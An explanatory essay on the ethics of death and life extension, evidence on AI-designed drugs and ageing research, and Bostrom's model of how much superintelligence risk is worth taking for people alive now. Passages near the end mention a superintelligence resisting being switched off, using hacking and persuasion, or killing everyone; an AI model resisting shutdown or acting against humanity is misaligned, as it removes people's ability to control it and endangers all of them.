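The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death can't harm us, because by the time it comes we no longer exist. Thomas Nagel replied in *Death* (1970) that people can suffer a misfortune without feeling anything bad. If a brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the state of a contented infant, he has lost a great deal even though he doesn't mind. On Nagel's view, which philosophers call the deprivation account, death harms people by depriving them of the good life they would otherwise have had.

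Suppose a woman dies of a heart attack at 80. If she would otherwise have had three healthy years and then three years of illness that were half as good, she has lost the equivalent of 4.5 healthy years. If she had been about to receive a treatment that restored the health of a twenty-year-old, she would have lost about 1,400 years on average, by Bostrom's estimate. Death at 80 therefore becomes a much greater harm once such a treatment exists. People who accept it calmly today may be right to do so in their own circumstances, but the same attitude could be wrong for someone about to receive the treatment.

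One could object that nobody can be deprived of something that was never available, just as nobody is unfortunate for lacking wings. Nagel thought inevitability makes less difference than this suggests. If everyone were bound to die after six months of agony, the agony would still be bad. Even if the objection is right, it doesn't count against developing the treatment, because the treatment would make the extra years available.

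On this account, death does not stop being bad at any particular age. In his letter, Bostrom concludes that any death before the universe runs down is premature if life is good. But that depends on life remaining good, and some philosophers deny that it would.

### Boredom and identity

Bernard Williams agreed that people usually have reason to avoid death, but argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that living for ever would be intolerable. He took the title from Karel Čapek's play about a woman who drinks an elixir of life. She has been 42 for three hundred years, everything bores her, and in the end she refuses another dose and dies.

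Williams thought her boredom was to be expected. People go on living for the sake of what he called categorical desires, such as to raise a child or finish a book. Wanting dinner is different, because dinner only matters to someone who is going to be alive anyway. Given endless time, a person with a settled character will fulfil her categorical desires or tire of them. If her character changes so much that new desires keep replacing the old ones, it is unclear whether the person enjoying the later centuries is still her, or why she should care about those centuries now.

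Philosophers have answered both halves of this dilemma. John Martin Fischer pointed out that many pleasures, such as music, good food and friendship, don't wear out if people leave enough time between them. Bostrom accepts that a very long life would need continued mental growth to avoid becoming static or repetitive, but he doesn't think such growth would replace one person with another. Walter Glannon had argued that a life of two hundred years or more would be undesirable because memories and plans could not connect a person to herself over that much time. Bostrom replies that the same reasoning would make it bad for a small child to grow up, since adults remember almost nothing of early childhood and small children make no plans for middle age.

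Williams was also writing about eternal life, and his argument doesn't establish whether boredom would set in after 150 years or 15,000. The timing would probably vary from person to person. Anyone who did become bored could stop prolonging their life, as his heroine does. Bostrom describes a long healthspan as an option that a person may decline to use at any point. That answers the fear of being trapped, although choosing to die may be much harder, for the person and their family, than dying when nobody has a choice.

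### Natural limits and the full cup

Kass believes people need a limit on how long they live. Bostrom (2005), in *In defense of posthuman dignity*, counts him among the "bioconservatives", who generally oppose using technology to modify human nature. In *L'Chaim and Its Limits* (2001), Kass asked whether professional tennis players would really enjoy playing a quarter more games. He thought that people take life seriously because they know it is short, and that only mortal beings can show courage by risking their lives. Daniel Callahan, another bioethicist, argued in *Setting Limits* (1987) that a natural lifespan ends around eighty, when most people have had the chance to work, love and raise a family. After that, he thought, public medicine should relieve suffering instead of prolonging life.

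People who didn't age could still die in accidents, so they could still be brave, and they would be risking far more years of life. It is harder to say whether they would take life less seriously. Bostrom mentions that life expectancy was once about twenty years in much of the world, and few people would go back to that for the sake of greater seriousness. But those averages were so low largely because many children died. Adults who survived childhood could often expect to reach old age, so the comparison is not a good test of what happens when adults live several times as long. The present limit is not necessarily the right one either. Bostrom says that the human lifespan evolved to suit the dangerous conditions of the Pleistocene, and evolution did not select for the length that would be best for the people living it.

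Bostrom calls a related position the "full cup" stance. It holds that dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but that living long past seventy makes a person little better off, because a full cup can't hold any more. This differs from the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, which says that people who die young have missed out on what others get. If everyone else lived to 500, a fair innings would be 500 years, but the full cup stance would still set the threshold at about seventy.

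If this stance is correct, waiting longer for safer AI becomes more attractive. Success would be worth less, since much of its benefit comes from very long lives, though better lives would still have some value. Young people would also have more to lose than the old, because a catastrophe could stop them from reaching seventy. A policy that gave priority to the worst off would then favour the young, who have time to wait.

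Bostrom replies that the stance confuses age with the problems that usually come with it. Old people today often face pain, illness, loneliness and a loss of independence, and it would be unsurprising if few wanted many more years of that. That doesn't mean extra years would be worth little to a seventy-year-old who had regained her health and whose friends and family could expect to live as long as she did.

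The reply is convincing against a fixed limit at seventy, but each extra year might still be worth slightly less than the one before, without ever being worth nothing. Bostrom allows for this in one of his models, where the value of a life rises with its length to the power of 0.74, a typical figure from health economics. If nothing else is discounted, a life 35 times as long is then worth about 14 times as much.

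### What old patients say they want

Bostrom also points to people already past seventy. Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998), in *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, asked 414 patients in four American medical centres to compare a year in their current health with a shorter time in excellent health. Fewer than a third rated their quality of life as excellent or very good, but most would give up very little time in exchange for excellent health.

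| Time they would give up out of 12 months | Share of patients |
| --- | --- |
| None | 41% |
| Up to one month | 28% |
| More than a month, but less than about 11½ months | 25% |
| About 11½ months or more | 6% |

On average, patients valued a year in their current health as much as 9.7 months in excellent health. The relatives and others who would have decided for them tended to overestimate how much time the patients would give up for excellent health. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up slightly less time than before.

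These answers are evidence against the idea that time after seventy is worth nothing, because anyone who believed that about her own life would happily trade months of it for comfort. The answers are weaker evidence on whether that time is worth only a little, because the question compares two ways of spending the same year of old age. A patient who thought a year at 85, sick or well, was worth a tenth of a year at 40 could give the same answers as one who thought the two years were worth the same.

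The patients weren't typical of everyone over eighty, either. The researchers excluded people in hospice or psychiatric care, those who didn't speak English and those expected to leave within three days, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*. Other groups have been more willing to trade years of life for better health. Ayalon and King-Kallimanis (2010) report in *Trading years for perfect health* that older Americans in a national sample treated 10 years in imperfect health as equal to 6.86 years in perfect health. Sherbourne, Keeler and colleagues (1999) report in *Relationship between age and patients' current health state preferences* that, among 17,707 outpatients, older people valued their current health less than younger people did, mostly because they were less healthy.

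Tsevat's own explanation is that people adapt to illnesses they once thought unbearable. This is a problem for Bostrom, because in his fable people fail to see how bad the dragon is because they have adapted to it, and so their acceptance of death counts for little. If adaptation also explains why sick patients want to go on living, it isn't clear why their judgement should count for more. Bostrom replies that these patients at least know what being old is like, though he concedes that an irrational fear of death might distort the judgement of people close to it.

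The patients' answers in the study also suggest that a cure for ageing would benefit them more by extending their lives than by improving their health. If 9.7 healthy months are worth 12 months of their current lives, restoring their health completely would make each month only about 24% more valuable to them.

When younger people are asked how long they would like to live, many name an age between 85 and 90. In a survey by Cohen and Langer (2005) that Bostrom cites, only 27% wanted to reach 100, but 64% said that living to 100 or beyond would be worth it if it required a careful diet, exercise and no smoking or alcohol. Bostrom suspects that people give the answer they think sounds wise until the choice seems real. A simpler explanation is that the second question made them picture a healthy centenarian. Under either explanation, the 27% figure is poor evidence about how long people would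 want to live if they stayed well.

### Rich people, old rulers and a crowded planet

A treatment could be good for each person who received it and still harm society. In the fable, rich people can bribe officials for a short reprieve, but not even the king can put off his turn for ever. Death now limits the advantages of the rich in the same way. A fortune that grows by 2% a year after inflation is about seven times as large after a century and 380 times as large after three centuries. An owner who didn't age would never have to divide it among heirs.

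Bostrom agrees that everybody should ideally have access to the technology, and lists this as one of three basic conditions for the transhumanist project, along with technological progress and security against existential risk. He treats it as a reason to develop the technology quickly, because people who die before it exists never get access. This is a good answer to anyone who would withhold a treatment until everyone can afford it, since societies don't ban cancer drugs on those grounds. But it doesn't explain how poor people would get the treatment, and faster invention alone won't ensure that they do.

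Death also removes people from power, so a cure for ageing would make a dictatorship easier to lock in and could keep the same people at the top of universities, companies and courts. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by the economist Pierre Azoulay and colleagues, found that after a star life scientist died, outsiders published more in that scientist's field. Institutions can get much of this benefit from fixed terms and compulsory retirement. Letting eminent scientists die of a curable condition to help their rivals seems hardly better than killing them for the same purpose. The objection has more force against dictators, who can abolish fixed terms, but withholding the cure from billions of people would be an extreme way to remove a few dictators.

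Crowding depends mainly on how many children people have. Suppose nobody ever died again and every couple had one child. Each generation would be half as large as the one before, so today's 8.2 billion people would have at most 4.1 billion children, who would have at most 2.05 billion, and so on. The total could never exceed 16.4 billion. With an average of one and a half children per couple, the limit would be about 33 billion. With two, the population would grow without limit, and people who stayed fertile for centuries might well want more than two. Bostrom suggests that people could have children later and less often, use resources more efficiently or eventually settle space.

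How much is lost by having fewer children depends on how one counts future lives. If the Earth can hold only so many people at a time, one person who lives for 800 years takes the place of ten who live for 80. Someone who adds up welfare impersonally may see little difference, apart from the years of frailty avoided and whatever is lost or gained by having fewer newcomers. On the person-affecting view the difference is enormous, because the people who already exist keep their lives and the others never exist to miss theirs. Bostrom imagines painlessly killing everyone and replacing them with the same number of very similar people, and says we should strongly resist this because human beings are not disposable. The example favours existing people, but because it involves killing, it doesn't show that extending lives is better than letting new people take over in the ordinary way.

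### Life after every problem is solved

At the end of the fable, the king tells his people that they have some reorganising to do. In the moral, Bostrom admits that the dragon's death leaves a frightening void, and that people will need new ways to keep very long lives meaningful. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he takes up a more extreme version of the problem, in which machines can do everything better than people. Paid work would no longer be necessary, and neither would many of the things people do in their free time. Someone who runs to stay healthy could take a pill instead, and a father who teaches his daughter to read might know that a machine would do it better.

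Bostrom argues that much of what makes life good would remain. People could still feel pleasure, appreciate beauty and do things for their own sake. They could also set themselves goals, as players do in a game. Some tasks would still need a particular person, as when a friend wants a song from you and not from a machine. Bostrom hinted at this last idea in his earlier letter, where the inhabitants of utopia keep some imperfections to honour old traditions and commitments.

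The philosopher Bernard Suits had already found a difficulty with relying on games. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles, and argued that this is what people would do in a world where machines met every need. But the book ends with a vision in which people in that world realise they are only playing and decide their lives are hardly worth living. People still enjoy chess decades after computers became unbeatable, which offers some reassurance, but today's players also have jobs, illnesses and relatives who need them, so their enjoyment doesn't show that games could fill a whole life.

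This worry applies as much to a thirty-year-old in a solved world as to a three-hundred-year-old. It is a reason to think carefully about how much to hand over to machines, but it has little bearing on a world that has cured ageing and still has other problems to solve.

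## Could AI defeat ageing and disease, and is superintelligence needed?

No approved drug slows human ageing, and nobody has yet made an old person young again. AI might change that, but how much longer people would live depends more on whether it can stop the risk of death from rising with age than on how many diseases it cures.

### Why curing diseases adds so little

In rich countries, an adult's chance of dying within a year roughly doubles every eight years. If the risk is 0.07% at age 30, it reaches 0.14% at 38, about 2.2% at 70 and nearly 13% at 90, and people live to 79 on average.

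If someone cured a disease that causes a quarter of the deaths at every age, the risk of dying would fall by a quarter but keep doubling, so it would return to its earlier level in a little over three years. The cure would have the same effect on survival as being about three years younger. This explains Bostrom's figure of six or seven years for curing all heart disease and cancer. If the two cause around two-fifths of deaths, curing both would add about six years.

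The table applies this simple model to larger changes, each beginning at age 30.

| Change | Average age at death |
| --- | --- |
| None | 79 |
| A quarter of deaths prevented at every age | 83 |
| Half prevented | 87 |
| Nine-tenths prevented | 106 |
| Risk doubles every 16 years instead of every eight | 114 |
| Risk stays at 0.07% | About 1,460 |

Halving the speed of ageing would extend life more than curing the diseases behind nine deaths in ten. Stopping ageing altogether would extend it far more, because someone with a constant 0.07% yearly risk of death can expect to live another 1/0.0007 years, or roughly 1,400. Bostrom takes this risk from healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries, where it ranges from 0.05% to 0.08%, which would give 2,000 and 1,250 more years respectively. Individual lifespans would vary widely. At 0.07%, about 7% of people would die within a century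 and half within 990 years.

This calculation assumes that hypothetical treatments restore everyone to the condition of a healthy 20-year-old and keep them there for centuries, and that the world is as safe as a rich country is now. An extra one in 1,000 chance each year of dying in a war or some other disaster would cut the figure to about 590 years. But most deaths at 20 to 25 have external causes, such as accidents, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent many of them, which would raise the figure.

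He also considers a case in which AI adds only 20 years of life because ageing remains untreated. A gain that small greatly reduces the AI risk worth taking for the sake of people alive today. Judging by the table, this case deserves as much attention as the 1,400-year one, since medicine would add roughly 20 years if it cured most diseases but not ageing.

### A century of biology in a decade

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024), the head of Anthropic, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of AI systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. He predicts that they would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. As McCarty summarises it in *Levers for Biological Progress*, this progress would include preventing and treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers. Amodei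 also suggests that the human lifespan might double to about 150, as life expectancy nearly did in the twentieth century. He grants that the earlier gains came mostly from preventing early deaths, which is very different from slowing ageing.

He starts from the claim that a few discoveries drive most progress in biology. These are usually new ways to measure living things or to change them precisely, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He thinks that roughly one is made each year, and that together they may account for more than half of all progress. If AI made them ten times as often, he argues, most of the rest of biology and medicine would speed up too.

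Amodei gives several reasons to think that a shortage of talent limits these discoveries. The same few people often make more than one of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many began as small projects that others thought unpromising, so money was not the main obstacle. Some could also have come much earlier. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but nobody realised for another 25 years that it could edit genes in general. Many discoveries also do not depend on one another, so many AI researchers could work on them at the same time.

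A lack of data could also explain the history of CRISPR. Biologists worked out that bacteria use it against viruses only after they had sequenced enough viral DNA to recognise fragments of it in the bacteria. Nobody had collected that data in 1990, so even a brilliant scientist could not have used it then. Amodei accepts that a lack of data can limit progress, and that cells take days to grow, animal experiments take months and human studies take years. This is why he is very sceptical that a hundred years of progress could happen in one year.

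Doing laboratory work ten times faster wouldn't make each medicine arrive ten times sooner. Suppose a drug needs four years of laboratory work and six years of trials. The faster laboratory work would cut the total from ten years to 6.4. Companies could test many more drugs at once, so a great many might arrive after 6.4 years, but a patient with five years to live would die before any of them arrived.

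Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Drugs that work very well get through faster, such as the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months. The vaccines are a poor guide to ageing, because people catch a virus within weeks, whereas ageing causes damage over decades. Amodei recognises this difference and hopes that better animal models, cell experiments or simulations will let researchers learn faster. He says his predictions aren't based on a rigorous method and will almost certainly prove wrong in detail.

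### AI-designed drugs in human trials

Rentosertib is one of the best tests so far of whether AI can both choose a target in the body and design a drug that acts on it. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an age-related disease that scars the lungs. Patients survive three to four years on average after diagnosis, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, an account by PUMCH, the Beijing hospital that led the main trial.

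The company Insilico Medicine used AI to identify a protein, TNIK, that nobody had previously linked to fibrosis, and then to design a molecule that blocks it. Going from finding the target to nominating a drug candidate took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2024). Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, estimates that traditional methods would have taken three to four years. A review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, advises caution about the 18-month figure because it comes from the industry itself.

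*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial of the drug in 71 patients in China. The researchers randomly assigned the patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which treatment each patient received. The trial's main purpose was to test safety. Between 72% and 83% of patients on the drug had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% on the placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

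The researchers also measured how much air patients could forcibly breathe out after a full breath. The 18 patients on the highest dose gained 98.4 ml on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.9 to 185.9 ml. The 17 on the placebo lost 20.3 ml, with an interval from a loss of 116.1 ml to a gain of 75.6 ml. The difference is about 119 ml, but its margin of error, roughly calculated from those intervals, is about 125 ml either way, so it could be due to chance. According to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements*, when the company first announced results in 2024, it gave the placebo group's loss as 62.3 ml, which made the drug look better than the published figure does. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that the quality-of-life results were "largely inconclusive".

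A larger trial of rentosertib began in September 2026. Researchers plan to give 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks and compare how quickly their breathing declines, according to *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*, a news report in Mexico's Excélsior. The lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects approval to take three to four years even if things go well (quoted in Insilico Medicine, 2026). His estimate for this stage alone is more than twice the time the AI took to find the target and design the drug.

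Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is closer to approval. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes it as designed with AI, although it acts on a protein that an older drug already targeted. Two trials enrolled a total of 1,801 patients. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update* reports that after 16 weeks, about three-quarters of patients with scalp psoriasis who took the drug had clear or almost clear scalps, compared with 7% on placebo in one trial and 13% in the other. These figures come from the drug's owner, Takeda, but they are much stronger than the results for rentosertib. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted the application, and Takeda expects a decision in the first quarter of 2027. Singh reported in February 2026 that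 the FDA had not yet approved any drug discovered by AI.

Regulators approve only about 12% of drug candidates that reach human trials, and that share has hardly changed in decades, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. AI may be starting to improve it. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that companies built around AI move 45% of their drugs past the middle stage of trials, compared with 29% for the whole industry, though the data are limited. If the other stages stayed the same, the overall success rate would rise from 12% to about 19%, a valuable gain that would still leave about four in five drugs failing.

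### Making old cells young

A technique called partial reprogramming comes closer to reversing ageing itself, which neither rentosertib nor zasocitinib is meant to do. The Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka won a Nobel Prize in 2012 for discovering four genes that can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic cell. Doing this fully inside a person would be disastrous, because a nerve cell, for example, would lose its specialised function and might form a tumour. Partial reprogramming switches on some of these genes for a limited time, in the hope of restoring a cell's youthful abilities without changing what kind of cell it is.

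In 2020, researchers in David Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard used three of the genes to regrow damaged optic nerves in mice and restore some of their sight. Life Biosciences is now testing the approach on people, as Ledford (2026) reports in *World-first*. The company plans to treat up to 12 people with glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve, and later to include some with another disease of the same nerve. Doctors inject a harmless virus that carries the genes into the eye. The genes are active only while the patient takes an antibiotic, so doctors can turn them off.

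Life Biosciences (2026) reported its first results in October. Three people had received the lowest dose, and after eight weeks none had suffered a serious side effect. In two of them, sensitivity to light had improved by more than four decibels at 28% or more of the points in a standard vision test. Park (2026), in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*, calls these early signs of better vision. But the trial had no placebo group, everyone knew who was getting the treatment, and people often do better on vision tests with practice. The result is a reason to continue to the next dose, as the trial's safety board recommended, but it doesn't yet show that the treatment works.

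Even if the treatment cured glaucoma, it would have rejuvenated only one type of cell in one small organ. The eye is a sensible place to start because side effects there are less likely to kill. The longevity researcher Matt Kaeberlein told Ledford that the potential for "catastrophic side effects is high", and some scientists fear that reprogramming could cause cancer. To lengthen lives, doctors would have to use reprogramming safely in the heart, blood vessels and brain. Life Biosciences says it is working on one age-related disease at a time, not trying to rejuvenate the whole body.

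### Why progress against ageing is slow

Life expectancy is still rising in rich countries, but more slowly than it used to. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (2025) finds that life expectancy rose by an average of 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. For people born between 1939 and 2000, the forecast gain per birth year is 37% to 52% smaller. The main reason is that so few people in rich countries now die young that preventing child deaths can't produce the same gains again. The forecasts still show a large slowdown even if future improvements are twice as fast as expected.

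S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), which examined the longest-lived countries. They found that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990, and judged radical life extension implausible this century unless medicine could markedly slow ageing itself. That exception matters because Amodei hopes AI will slow ageing. We can learn from past trends that ordinary medicine is running out of easy gains, but not whether a new kind of medicine will work.

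Similar pessimism has been wrong before. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* points out that many people in the 1960s thought death rates had nearly stopped falling, but better prevention and treatment of heart disease then brought them down further. Longevity is still improving in parts of Spain, Italy and Switzerland. But another advance of the same kind, against cancer or dementia, would add years, not centuries, to the average life.

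Attempts to treat ageing directly have a poor record. In 2008 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline paid $720 million for Sirtris, which was developing drugs inspired by resveratrol, a substance in red wine. Resveratrol later failed to lengthen the lives of healthy mice on a normal diet, and GlaxoSmithKline closed Sirtris in 2013. In 2020 a drug meant to clear worn-out cells did no better than a placebo against knee arthritis. Other drugs make mice live longer, but mice live only two or three years, so nobody knows how much of the effect would carry over to people.

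Testing an ageing drug on people takes so long partly because researchers must wait for enough of them to die. By a standard formula, a trial needs about 630 deaths to have a good chance of detecting a drug that cuts death rates by a fifth. At the risks used earlier, that would take nearly three years with 10,000 people aged 70, and about 19 years with 10,000 people aged 38. If the drug halved death rates, 65 deaths would be enough, and a trial of the 70-year-olds could finish in about five months. This supports Amodei's point that very effective treatments need much shorter trials.

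But the benefits of a drug that only slowed ageing would build up slowly, however good it was. A drug that made the risk of death double every 16 years instead of every eight would be the greatest advance in the history of medicine, yet it would reduce death rates by only 4% after one year and about 20% after five. Extra intelligence would not speed this up, because the benefits would appear only as patients aged. A treatment that reversed ageing would show its effects much sooner.

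Researchers could avoid the wait if they had a reliable marker of ageing, such as a blood test that showed within months whether a treatment would lengthen life. Several "ageing clocks" estimate a person's biological age from chemical patterns in blood or tissue. Insilico says that a study published in 2026 found lower biological ages on six such clocks after treatment with rentosertib. But nobody has shown that lowering a clock's estimate makes people live longer. A treatment could change a marker that predicts age without slowing ageing, just as dyeing grey hair does. Regulators have not accepted any clock as a substitute for observing illness and death. Amodei thinks a trustworthy marker may be what the field most needs.

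Changes to drug approval rules could save some time. In 2026 the FDA decided to make one good trial its default requirement for approving a new drug. BioWorld's *Changing US FDA trial default a global matter* warns that the benefits may be smaller than the agency expects, because other countries and insurers have their own demands.

AI could also help companies avoid trials that are likely to fail. One firm, BioinvestGPT, simulated six trials before their results were known and predicted five of the outcomes correctly, according to KSL. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in nine, so the record is promising but far too short to rely on. The firm's one mistake was predicting success for a heart drug that failed to prevent heart attacks and strokes.

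### Would specialised AI be enough?

None of these treatments came from a superintelligence. Insilico used software built for biology and chemistry. AlphaFold, which earned its creators a Nobel Prize, can do little besides predict the shapes of proteins. Nothing in a program like this would lead it to resist being switched off. If specialised tools could defeat ageing, people alive today could live much longer without anyone taking the risk of building a superintelligence.

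The slowness of trials strengthens the case for the specialised route, because superintelligence can add less the more progress depends on waiting for results in patients and cells. Suppose a treatment takes ten years to test. If a superintelligence could design it in a week, patients would get it after about ten years, compared with about twelve if scientists with specialised tools needed two years to design it.

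This comparison assumes that both would choose the right treatment. At present, about 12% of candidates succeed. If each trial lasted six years and scientists could test only one idea at a time, they would wait about 50 years on average for a drug that worked. With a 50% success rate, they would wait 12 years. Companies test many ideas at once, so the real difference is smaller, but better judgement about what to test could save far more time than faster design.

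Amodei thinks general AI is needed because a tool that only analyses data cannot improve bad data or decide that a question needs a different experiment. He has in mind a "virtual biologist" that would do nearly everything human biologists do, from inventing new ways to measure cells to directing robots in a laboratory. He says the most common misunderstanding of his view is to think of AI as a tool for analysing data. Specialised systems work best when researchers can already define the problem precisely and have plenty of good data, as they did with the shapes of proteins. Ageing may need a virtual biologist more than most diseases do, because it affects every organ through many interacting processes, and no one yet knows which of them a drug should target.

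So far, companies have applied AI mostly to the easier part of the work. KSL cites a McKinsey report that investment in AI drug discovery reached $8.4 billion in 2025, with most of the attention on designing molecules rather than proving that they work in people. Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of the work on AlphaFold, had raised at least $7.7 billion by late 2026 without testing a drug on anyone, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight*. The company has yet to show that better protein predictions lead to better medicines, but it may simply be at an early stage, so this doesn't mean the specialised route will fail.

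A middle course would be to use a general system about as capable as a good human scientist, which would fall well short of superintelligence. It could read the literature, suggest experiments and operate the specialised tools, while people decided what to test and kept control of the laboratories. Amodei's country of geniuses, by contrast, would consist of many copies of an AI that surpassed Nobel Prize winners. They would probably also be very good at hacking and persuasion, two of the skills that Irving thinks could make AI a threat to humanity, so anyone who hopes to avoid the dangers of superintelligence can't assume that Amodei's version would be safe. Specialised tools carry a risk too, because software that designs medicines might also help someone design a pathogen.

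Specialised AI could plausibly help to cure many separate diseases. If those cures prevented half of deaths at each age, life expectancy would rise by roughly 8 years, and if they prevented nine-tenths, by roughly 26 (see the first table). Nobody knows whether specialised AI or superintelligence could slow or stop ageing. The evidence so far shows that specialised AI can produce good drugs for targets that biologists choose, and perhaps find a few new targets of its own.

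Even a modest gain could matter a lot if it kept people alive until a better treatment arrived. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) argued that small successes in treating ageing could lead to much larger ones. De Grey noted that Sinclair, whose laboratory later did the work on optic nerves, expected medicine to lengthen human life only modestly, by perhaps 30%. He thought Leon Kass, an opponent of life extension, understood the possibilities better, because one success encourages researchers to go further. People would reach "escape velocity" once medicine added more than a year to their remaining life expectancy for each year that passed. If an early treatment gave a woman of 60 another 20 healthy years, researchers would have those 20 years to look for the next one.

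Medicine is nowhere near that speed. The forecasts imply that each year's newborns will live only about a quarter of a year longer than those born the year before. Most of today's old people would die long before such small gains made much difference to them. If superintelligence could stop ageing in 15 years and the specialised route would take 35, about 1.2 billion people would die in the 20 years between, at today's death rate. Nobody can estimate either date with confidence. A healthy 20-year-old would probably live to see both, so even a large difference in speed would matter little to them.

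### Freezing the dead

Cryonics is a proposed way for people who die before a cure arrives to benefit from it later. Soon after a person's heart stops, a team cools the body or the head, replaces much of its water with chemicals that prevent ice from forming, and stores it in liquid nitrogen at about −196°C. Proponents hope that future doctors will be able to repair the damage, cure whatever killed the person and reverse their ageing.

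Nobody has revived a person stored this way. In 2023, researchers at the University of Minnesota transplanted rat kidneys that they had kept at very low temperatures for up to 100 days, and the kidneys worked well enough to keep the rats alive. A human brain is several hundred times as heavy as a rat's kidney, which makes it much harder to cool and warm evenly, and it would also have to keep the fine structure that holds memories.

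If cryonics worked, far fewer lives would be lost during a wait for safer AI, because people who died in that time might be revived later. For now, cryonics makes almost no difference to that loss, since only a few hundred people have ever been preserved and about 170,000 die every day. Even if everyone who died were frozen and had a 5% chance of revival, 95% of the expected loss from waiting would remain.

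## If only people alive now count, how much AI risk is worth taking?

Nobody can yet rely on cryonics, so people who hope for a much longer life need life-extending medicine to arrive before they die, and they need to survive the technology that produces it. Bostrom described this conflict in the last section of *Astronomical Waste*, where he asks what a person-affecting utilitarian should do.

Bostrom thought the answer depended on whether anyone now alive might benefit from the settlement of space. If nobody could, preventing extinction would be one good cause among several, but if even one person could, the stakes for that person might be astronomical. Extra money does little for people whose basic needs are met, and Bostrom doubted that Bill Gates was much better off than many people of modest means. But advanced technology might turn resources into greater mental powers and perhaps billions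 of years of experience, and he saw no clear reason why the benefits of those should diminish in the same way. Even a small chance of such a life could be worth more than everything else a person had to look forward to.

On this view, the people alive today have to live long enough to reach the stars themselves. A person-affecting utilitarian must therefore weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. The 2003 paper doesn't say how to weigh them.

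### Launch now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom turns his comparison of humanity with a heart patient into a calculation. He puts numbers on how long the patient could expect to live without the operation, how likely she is to die during it, how good her life would be afterwards, and how quickly the operation is becoming safer. He treats the launch of superintelligence as a single event, although he expects the real process to be more gradual. He also leaves out questions he calls "arcane", such as whether digital minds have moral status.

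He begins with a choice between launching at once and never launching. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. With it, there is a probability x that everyone dies immediately, and otherwise medicine stops ageing and people live another 1,400 years on average. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

The general version uses the hazard rate m, which is the chance of dying in a year. If it stays constant, life expectancy is 1/m years, so one in 40 gives 40 years. Let m₀ be the hazard rate before AGI and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Never launching is worth q₀/m₀ to the average person, and launching is worth (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. Launching is therefore better if

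x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

The table applies this formula to different medical outcomes. Bostrom discusses the gains of 20 and 1,360 years. The other two gains are roughly what a 30-year-old would get if medicine halved the risk of death at every age, or if people aged half as fast.

| Years that success adds to the average of 40 | Highest risk worth taking | Highest risk if later life is also twice as good |
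| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 (half as many deaths at each age) | 17% | 58% |
| 20 | 33% | 67% |
| 35 (ageing at half speed) | 47% | 73% |
| 1,360 (no ageing) | 97% | 99% |

So the 97% depends on a complete cure for ageing, though the cure need not be certain for a risky launch to raise life expectancy. Suppose a superintelligence that spared humanity had only a one in ten chance of stopping ageing, and did nothing else to lengthen life. The average person could then expect to live another 176 years after a successful launch, and launching would raise life expectancy even if the risk were as high as 77%. In a calculation that adds up years, a small chance of a very long life can outweigh almost everything else, much as an enormous future population does in the case for longtermism.

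Launching also looks better compared with "never" than it might compared with a more realistic alternative, such as launching later. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a ban with no end date, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. If people can wait until the danger is smaller, they should ask how long to wait.

### When to stop waiting

Suppose a launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone. In Bostrom's model, one person in 40 dies during a year's wait. Each of them loses a 50% chance of a very long life, so their deaths do as much harm as adding 1.25 percentage points to the risk. People also live through the year of waiting, which reduces the net harm slightly, to the equivalent of about 1.2 points. Waiting is worthwhile if a year of safety research cuts the risk by more than that.

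If research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, it cuts the 50% risk by only half a percentage point in the first year, and launching at once is better. If it removes 10% a year, it cuts the risk by five points in the first year, and waiting is clearly better. But each further year of waiting removes fewer points, because less risk remains, and does more harm, because the people who die that year miss a launch that was more likely to succeed. The best time to launch is when the benefit of waiting another year equals the harm.

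To find that time, Bostrom writes the average person's life expectancy as a function of the launch date t:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

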